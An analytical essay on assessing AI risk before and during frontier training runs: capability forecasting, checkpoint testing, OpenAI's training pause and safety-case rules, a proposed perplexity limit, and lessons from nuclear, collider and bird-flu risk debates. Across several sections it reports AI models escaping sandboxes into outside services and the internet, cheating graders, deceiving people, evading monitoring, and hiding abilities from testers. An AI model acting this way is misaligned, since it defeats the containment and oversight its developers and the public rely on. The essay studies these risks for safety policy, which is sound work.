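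However, nobody can tell from a loss of 0.77 whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

Some researchers try to forecast abilities directly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods by checking how well each would have predicted past results. Some methods predict a test score straight from computing power or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and derive the score from that. Apollo Research, which took part in the study, gives forecasts for tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research, with one forecast for models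 with basic tools and prompts and a higher one for models whose users have refined both. A developer would need the higher forecast for a risk analysis, since determined attackers will also refine their tools and prompts.

Any forecast of this kind assumes that the trend will continue. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general ability began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A forecast that extended the old trend from that month would have predicted only slightly more than half of the gain that followed.

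Results from the previous model can mislead for the same reason. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardest test network. Early versions of the new model are a better guide. OpenAI suspected that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, and further tests later confirmed it. But developers can get this kind of evidence only after training has begun.

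The security of the training environment, by contrast, can be tested before the model exists, by having people attack it. But a good result only shows that those particular attackers failed. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI described work to secure its research environments after its models had broken into Hugging Face. About a month later, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models reached outside services through a flaw involving DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.

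### Checks during training

Since no forecast is reliable enough to cover the whole run, Caputo and colleagues recommend that companies assess risk repeatedly, from before pretraining until after release. According to a summary in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time computing power, adjusted for better techniques, doubled. Anthropic's policy at the time set the interval at a fourfold increase or three months, whichever came sooner.

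The difference matters if an ability develops quickly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. A dangerous ability could plausibly emerge over a threefold increase or less. Suppose such an ability develops between 5 and 15 times the computing power at the start of the run. A developer that tests at 4 times and 16 times would find nothing at the first test and the complete ability at the second. A developer that tests at every doubling would also test at 8 times, and might detect the ability while it was still weak.

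Frequent testing takes a lot of time, though. A run that ends at 100 times its starting point passes six doublings. If each doubling required the 20 business days of testing that the EU's Code normally expects for a full assessment, the tests alone would take over five months. Developers therefore need quick tests at most checkpoints and full assessments at a few. The quick tests should have a wider safety margin because they are more likely to miss something.

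A schedule of analyses based on computing power will miss some increases in risk. Reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal without making it any better at predicting text, and a model becomes more dangerous if the developer gives it internet access or lets it work on other models. A developer should therefore start a new analysis whenever something undermines the old one. The trigger could be a test score above the forecast range, a new tool, a security flaw, an attempt by the model to get around a restriction, or a plan to let more staff use the model. The developer can list these triggers before training begins.

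### A pause and new rules at OpenAI

On 20 September, after the agent reached the chatbot service, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It was the company's second pause since the Hugging Face break-in.

On 28 September, while work was still stopped, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

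According to Bu (卜) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover the training itself, the sandbox (the isolated set of computers in which the model works) and live monitoring. Staff and AI agents look for flawed tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating, and track whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Testers continually attack the sandbox. If nobody responds to a high-priority monitoring alert by the deadline, the run stops automatically.

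A colleague outside the team that wrote the safety argument then looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a "dissent report". The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the documents, and any one of them can veto the run. The company should have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on the argument if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, OpenAI would look for the root cause and publish its findings.

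These are useful requirements, and a company can meet most of them without knowing how capable the model will be. The dissent report also partly counters the confirmation bias that critics see in safety cases. The monitoring is harder to get right. Bu reports that it should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, which leaves open whether it would catch new kinds. A monitor this sensitive will also raise many false alarms. If agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff receive 1,000 false alerts daily. They can't stop the run for each one, so they have to decide which alerts are high priority, and they could give a real warning low priority.

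OpenAI resumed work on 1 October after an 11-day pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company announced this only on 23 October, when it said it had tightened security controls and barred internet access during frontier training.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages for a model: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company reviews the model before each move to the next stage. During research, it keeps the model in a sandbox without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether the sandbox is secure. Before and during staff use, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. For release, it adds protection against misuse by the public. These rules start at an earlier stage than OpenAI's framework for Californian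 and EU law, under which assessments cover released models and only some internal use.

OpenAI's system automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, but someone must first notice a problem. Anthropic didn't discover a January break-in by one of its models until August.

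The pause is evidence that a leading company will stop valuable work when something goes wrong. It is weaker evidence for the earlier analysis, since the company stopped because a model had already got out.

### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to their models' capabilities, based partly on perplexity. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

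Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a test text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/16. The square root, 1/4, is the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, and perplexity is 1 divided by that:

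*perplexity = 1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4*

The model's perplexity is 4, which means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the two models' losses are about 1.39 and 0.69.

OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. In perplexity, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.1. Because the improvement multiplies across tokens, the newer model would give the correct text of a 100-token passage about 10 billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

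Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Altman and Brockman add that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people themselves become more capable. Their concern extends to AI with good intentions. In a passage that Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes, they warn that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. A shared limit would also keep cautious companies from falling behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. (Dario Amodei's rival plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes a waiting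 period before a new model helps build the next.)

Perplexity suits a decision made before training because a developer can forecast it from small models and refuse to start a run that would cross the limit. The developer can also measure it with little computation as the run proceeds. Unlike a limit on computing power, a perplexity limit also accounts for more efficient training methods.

### Kaplan's objections

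Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses and offering to work on shared measures. The main objection is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. Sina Finance (2026) gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
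| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz likewise finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

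A limit on pretraining alone would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including cheating that the graders miss. Sina Finance cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

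Kaplan also objects that the companies' figures aren't comparable, because each tests its models on its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared test. They worry more about gaming, which Kaplan raises too. For example, a company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick, but they would have to read the training methods and data to find subtler ones.

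Researchers would also keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, models could improve very suddenly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party applies it, because it would allow more time and others could add limits on reinforcement learning later.

These objections are strong reasons not to treat a perplexity above the limit as evidence that a model is safe, but weaker reasons not to use the limit to stop a run. A company that expects its model to have much lower perplexity than any model studied so far has good reason to wait, even if some models above the limit are dangerous too. However, the limit will sometimes block a model like GPT-4.5 that turns out to be less capable than its loss suggests.

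### Beyond a forecast and a promise

A sceptic could say that any analysis before training is only a guess about the model and a promise to stop if the guess is wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives this view some support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even for the next few months. A law that required developers to prove in advance that the finished model would be safe would either ban frontier training or reward confident guesses.

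But the promise to stop depends on things that already exist. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a run produces a model capable of serious damage outside its sandbox. The planned tests have a 20 percent chance of missing this, and the sandbox has a 10 percent chance of failing to hold such a model:

*20% × 20% × 10% = 0.4%*

The developer can do little to check the first number before the run. It can gather evidence about the other two by trying the tests on existing models with known abilities and by having its strongest model attack the sandbox. It should also consider whether the tests and the sandbox would fail together, because a model that can hide its abilities from testers may be unusually good at escaping. If the sandbox contained only half of the models that the tests missed, the risk would be 2 percent, five times the original estimate.

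Requirements that apply before training can therefore cover test results for the sandbox, the monitoring and the shutdown system, as well as how the developer will use the model while training continues. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A company could report all of these before a training run starts.

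It can also make the forecast more useful by requiring a range and setting consequences for results outside it. For instance, a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate as long as the model solves no more than 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and predict that it will solve 15 to 25 percent. A score of 28 percent would trigger a new analysis, and a score above 30 percent would stop the run until the developer had justified stronger safeguards. Approval to start would cover training only up to the next check, so the developer would need new evidence to continue even if every forecast had been right.

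## What can be demanded when estimates are unreliable?

Suppose a developer calculates that its next model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a global catastrophe, and no reviewer can find a mistake in the calculation. The reviewers should still believe the risk is higher, because careful people make mistakes that nobody notices far more often than one time in a billion. The chance of a mistake therefore matters more here than the calculated figure.

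Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. A stated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The total risk also has to cover the case in which the argument is flawed:

*total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)*

Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer's argument is flawed, and that a catastrophe would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening:

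*(0.999 × 1 in a billion) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 10,000) = about 1 in 10 million*

That total is a hundred times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined its calculation and got 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

This possibility, known as model uncertainty, matters most when the stated risk is tiny. It would make almost no difference to a stated risk of 10 percent. Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any error in an estimate of one in a billion will mean the true risk is higher, because there is very little room for it to be lower.

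The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. An argument can go wrong in its arithmetic, in its model of the situation, or in the theory behind the model. Lord Kelvin, for example, calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. AI risk analysts have far less established theory to work with than Kelvin did.

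### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion could set fire to the air. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction might spread around the world. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the two rates. Where they were unsure how readily nitrogen reacts, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They still concluded that the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

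The physicist Adrian Kent finds this analysis convincing, but in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) he points out that the analysis gives no probability of disaster and no results from which anyone could calculate one. Konopinski and colleagues also allowed for the remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way and recommended further work.

The best-known number from this episode dates from 1959, when the physicist Arthur Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about this, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The Guardian's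 *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) misreports the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

The physicists' argument was better than Compton's number because it showed that a particular route to disaster should fail even on pessimistic assumptions, and another physicist could check each assumption. But such an argument covers only the reactions that the people making it thought of, and even experts in a field they understand well can miss one. In 1954, Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

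### How safe is "safe" for a particle collider?

In 1999, some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. Physicists had speculated about strangelets, clumps of an exotic kind of matter. If strangelets could be stable and negatively charged, and the collider made one, it might absorb ordinary matter until none was left.

Two groups of physicists looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and the Moon is still there. A group led by Arnon Dar used the rate at which stars explode to argue that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this by the world's population at the time:

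*2 in 100 million × 6 billion people = 120 deaths*

The most cautious limit from the other group, Busza and colleagues, was 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths. Nobody would have let Brookhaven run an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and Kent argues that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. People ordinarily weigh a small chance of a large loss by multiplying the probability by the size of the loss, although Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population.

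Both figures are upper bounds, and if current theory is right, the true risk is zero. Kent's complaint was that physicists had presented the bounds as reassuring on their own, not that the collider would kill anyone. In their first version, Busza and colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such remarks and said that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable, though they still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. By Kent's account, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven made no known attempt to seek approval again.

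Kent also tried to work out what limit would be consistent with other policy. British rules on radioactive waste rejected a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applying the same average to everyone on Earth gives:

*(1 in a million × 5) ÷ 6 billion = about 1 in a quadrillion per year*

If future generations count too, Kent's limit becomes ten million times stricter.

The argument from cosmic rays had a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. But by then the collider had been running for five years, justified by a flawed argument. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory also undermined the assumptions behind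 an earlier reassurance, the physicist Frank Wilczek's argument that colliders of the time couldn't make black holes.

When CERN built the Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against danger from black holes. Any black hole the collider made should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, any that grew quickly would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because if one argument fails, the next still gives a reason to think the collider is safe.

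Mangano is also reported to have mentioned a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number means little when the estimate is far more likely than that to be wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest a more useful test. If society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from the collider, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, then the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They found no substantive argument for a figure that low.

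The weakest part of Ord and colleagues' method is that it needs the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails, which hardly anyone can estimate. A flawed proof that dropping a pencil is safe doesn't make pencils dangerous. They accept this for pencils, because nobody can suggest how dropping one would end the world. For strangelets, there was at least a suggested mechanism. The case for a probability well above zero is stronger for AI, because models have already broken out of test environments and into real systems.

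### Two estimates of one laboratory's risk

In 2012, two research groups reported that they had adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread between mammals. Supporters hoped the work would help identify dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. The researchers had agreed in January of that year to pause the work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for such experiments, known as gain-of-function research, and asked an advisory board to review them.

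The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby had estimated the risk from US records, which showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at high-containment laboratories, or about 0.2 percent a year. They put the chance that an infection would spread widely at 5 to 60 percent:

*0.2% × 5% = 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year*

*0.2% × 60% = about 1 in 800 per laboratory per year*

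Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu groups, objected that these figures ignored the precautions at the group's laboratory in Rotterdam. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the fact that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, which suggested a rate below 1 per 70,000 person-years. Fouchier then reduced the risk for each precaution. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed every reduction:

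| Reason for lower risk | Fouchier divides the risk by | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | Some strains have no vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Staff may not notice the exposure |
| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
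| Quarantine | 100 | No data support it, and someone must notice the infection first |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Nobody can know this before the experiment |

Fouchier concluded that a laboratory with ten staff would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a rate about 40 million times higher for one laboratory.

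They also criticized the starting point. If nobody has seen an event in a given number of laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. In one group of US government laboratories, staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, people carried dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless or didn't know what it contained, so better cabinets in the first laboratory would not have protected staff in the next.

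Fouchier was right that some allowance is due for unusually good precautions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed. But Ord's formula shows how little weight the final figure can bear. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier is wrong and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is right. The yearly risk is then at least:

*1 in 1,000 × 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 10 million*

That is over 3,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate. To rely on the figure of once in 33 billion years, a regulator would have to be almost certain of all six reductions, including several that Fouchier openly assumed.

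The US government commissioned a larger study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accident in US research of this kind causing a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, but even the lowest figure would require more than 600,000 laboratories like Fouchier's. For deliberate misuse, the 2017 paper reports only Gryphon's conclusion that the risk was about as serious as the risk from accidents. The paper doubles the accident figure to include misuse, which is a rough way to account for what thieves and terrorists might intend.

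The study didn't produce a number that everyone accepted. The advisory board recommended resuming funding once there was a framework for reviewing such experiments, and the government resumed it in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The 2023 editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* said that the controversy "was never resolved".

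*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) notes that a risk that is low for one laboratory in one year can become much higher across many laboratories and years. It counts 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu in 2017. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic, the chance that at least one would do so within a decade would be about 1.4 percent.

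In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that such experiments should go ahead only if their benefits sufficiently outweigh the risks and nobody can get the same benefits more safely. Reviewers can often judge the second condition even when they disagree enormously about the danger. The same condition could apply to AI developers. If a model restricted to vetted laboratories would provide most of the benefits a developer promises from a public release, the developer should have to explain why it needs the public release.

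### Should companies calculate the chance of losing control?

In May 2025, Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the probability that a highly advanced AI would escape human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the Guardian. He put the probability that such an AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent. He hoped that if several companies reached similar figures, governments would become willing to agree on safety rules.

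The precedent gives this proposal less support than its name suggests, because the Los Alamos report contained no probability. The report also relied on physical theory about how hot air loses energy, and nobody has comparable laws for how an advanced AI would behave.

Tegmark and three students offer a method for one part of the problem in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They had weaker AI models try to catch stronger ones in games, then calculated how well a chain of models would work if each supervised a slightly stronger one. They measured ability on the scale used for chess ratings. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would win about ten games in eleven, the success rate of supervision ranged from 9 percent in a simulated escape to 52 percent in a debating game. Nobody knows which game is most like real life, and Engels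 and colleagues acknowledge that playing at escape is very different from escaping.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) had already argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments shouldn't use such figures at all. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but human extinction by AI has none. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk of larger ones, but there is no equivalent theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 percent or more. The median superforecaster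 put it at 0.38 percent.

A forecaster's record on other questions can't show whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1 percent. That forecaster would badly exaggerate the probability of very rare dangers. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters, which would raise those groups' average risk estimates.

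Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political objection. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not meet that standard. They therefore put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions, and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstand Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about a unique event. But they largely agree that people can assign such probabilities. They doubt that anyone has good enough evidence to base laws on them. A reader who commented on their essay made the better objection that if the estimates are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and policies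 should also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

The same problem applies to a developer that calls its risk "very low". That is also a probability estimate with no past cases behind it, and the developer is using it to justify exposing other people to danger. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. But if a critic's estimate of 10 percent is too weak to justify a ban, a developer's estimate of one in a million is too weak to prove that its model is safe. A developer that wants permission to take the risk needs another kind of evidence.

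Their essay also points out a difficulty with Ord's formula. No model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so that number has to be a guess. But leaving it out amounts to guessing zero, which is certainly too low. The formula is more useful for working out what a developer would have to believe to meet a given risk limit. Suppose the limit is 2 in a million a year, and a catastrophe would be 10 percent likely if the safety argument were flawed. The developer would have to believe that the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 50,000. Few people could say that about any argument about a new AI model, especially after METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

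### Making a mistake less likely, or less harmful

A developer in this position can strengthen its argument or make a flaw in it less dangerous. If it reduced the chance that a flaw would lead to catastrophe from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, it could meet the same limit with a 1 in 500 chance of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues recommend strengthening the argument by having other people repeat the calculations and by looking for a separate argument that leads to the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. Such independence is rare, however. Kent warns that the physicists' theory and their evidence from cosmic rays shared some assumptions, and two AI safety arguments might both fail if a model detected that it was being tested. Assigning someone to find mistakes also helps. Kent's earlier paper, *Problems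 with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls for a devil's advocate, a role much like that of the colleague who writes OpenAI's dissent reports.

Analysts can also offer an upper bound instead of a best estimate. Kent asks whether people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was equal to the bound. This test is fair because it doesn't reward optimism, but useful bounds are hard to get for AI. As with OpenAI's tests of Astra, a test record with no failures can still be consistent with a failure rate too high for a model doing millions of tasks, and the developer has to start counting again with each new model. Bounds work better for narrow claims, such as how often attackers get past a particular filter.

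A larger safety margin helps if the inputs are somewhat wrong, for example if there are 40 criminal gangs instead of 10, but it helps much less if the whole argument is wrong. An estimate of 1 in a billion is a 2,000th of a limit of 2 in a million. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a catastrophe would then be 10 percent likely, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, which is 500 times the limit.

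Releasing a model in stages limits the harm from a flaw. For the collider, Kent suggested cautious preliminary experiments to test the physics first. An AI developer can widen access gradually, but each stage has to be big enough to reveal the problem. Suppose a model causes serious harm once in every 100,000 user-months. A one-month trial with 1,000 users has about a 99 percent chance of producing no serious incidents. If the developer then opens the model to 10 million people, there would be 100 serious incidents on average in the first month. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 user-months without an incident.

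Staging also works only if the early harms are small and the developer can still withdraw the model. It works fairly well against fraud and bad medical advice. It offers little protection against a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do something irreversible, or against an engineered virus that needs to escape only once.

The remaining option is to refuse permission until the evidence improves. How useful this is depends on whether anyone can get better evidence in the meantime. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* warns that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several powers of ten. Suppose the risk from a model is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.01 percent. The average is about 5 percent, which matches neither possibility. The developer should wait if six months of tests could show which figure is right, but if no available test could, the same doubt will remain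 after six months. A regulator that imposes a pause should therefore say which results would end it and who has to produce them. The gain-of-function funding pause lasted three years and led to a study and a review process, but the two sides still disagreed about the danger.

### Precaution and the cost of waiting

According to the precautionary argument, people shouldn't wait for good evidence of a danger when the harm could be enormous and permanent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this to AI by comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. The bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be for a warning to deserve serious attention. As with AI, the engineers had no large trials to rely on, and experts often have to base rough probabilities on qualitative judgement. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people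 can't avoid using such estimates.

This principle could forbid almost anything. Someone could demand a ban on a new app by claiming it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this problem isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the claims are guesses, and that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates. But the risk could matter even if the figures are far too high. The median superforecaster's 0.38 percent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. If that were a thousand times too high, the expected toll among 8 billion people would still be about 400 deaths a year. This is a good reason to fund research and safeguards, but a weaker reason to stop one particular model, because the forecast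 covers all AI for most of a century.

Delaying a model can also lead to deaths. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. A one-year delay would then mean 10,000 more deaths, the same average loss as a 1 in 800,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. If a year of safety work would reduce the chance of extinction by more than that, the delay would save more lives on average than it loses, even without counting future generations. So a small reduction in the worst risk can justify a long delay, but only if the delay brings about that reduction. If a less careful competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, patients may benefit, but the world may be no safer.

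Kent considered the complaint that very strict limits are "impossibly Utopian" and would stop much of human activity. He thought people accept this too readily, since physicists could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on collider risk a great deal if they had tried. He also conceded that his limit of 1 in a quadrillion might be too strict once benefits are considered. The complaint has more force for AI. Physicists can rule out some events using well-tested physical laws, but no foreseeable evidence about software and its users could support a bound of 1 in a quadrillion. A statute with that limit would ban frontier AI while appearing only to regulate it. People who want a ban should argue for it openly so that others can weigh its drawbacks.

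A developer with a safe model should be able to meet any demand for evidence. The demand can be stricter for steps that nobody can reverse. For example, good test results and a review by people trying to prove the model dangerous might be enough for a regulator to let a developer offer it to vetted users, but not to let the developer publish its weights.

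## Who should judge the analysis, and what if it fails?

When a developer and a reviewer disagree, as Anthropic and METR did over the threshold for automated research, someone has to decide whether the developer may proceed, and more evidence won't always arrive in time. The outcome then depends on which side has to make its case (the burden of proof) and how convincing that case must be (the standard of proof). If neither side can make its case, the side with the burden loses.

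US law puts the burden of proof on the company for new drugs and on the government for dietary supplements. To sell a new drug, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration adequate tests of its safety and "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that it works. If the studies are missing or inconclusive, the company can't sell the drug. A company can usually sell a dietary supplement without approval, and the government has to prove that the supplement is unsafe before forcing it off the market, so a supplement can stay on sale when evidence about its safety is lacking.

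In an ordinary US civil case, the side with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous enough to block. If the government has to prove danger to that standard, it loses and the developer releases the model. If the developer instead has to show with 95 percent confidence that the model is safe, the developer loses. The two rules give different results for every model whose chance of being dangerous is between 5 and 50 percent.

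A good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the training records and the staff who understand both. A government that must prove danger has to get much of its evidence from the company it wants to stop. The usual objection is that officials take the blame for a disaster but rarely for the benefits people miss while a product waits for approval, so they tend to be too cautious.

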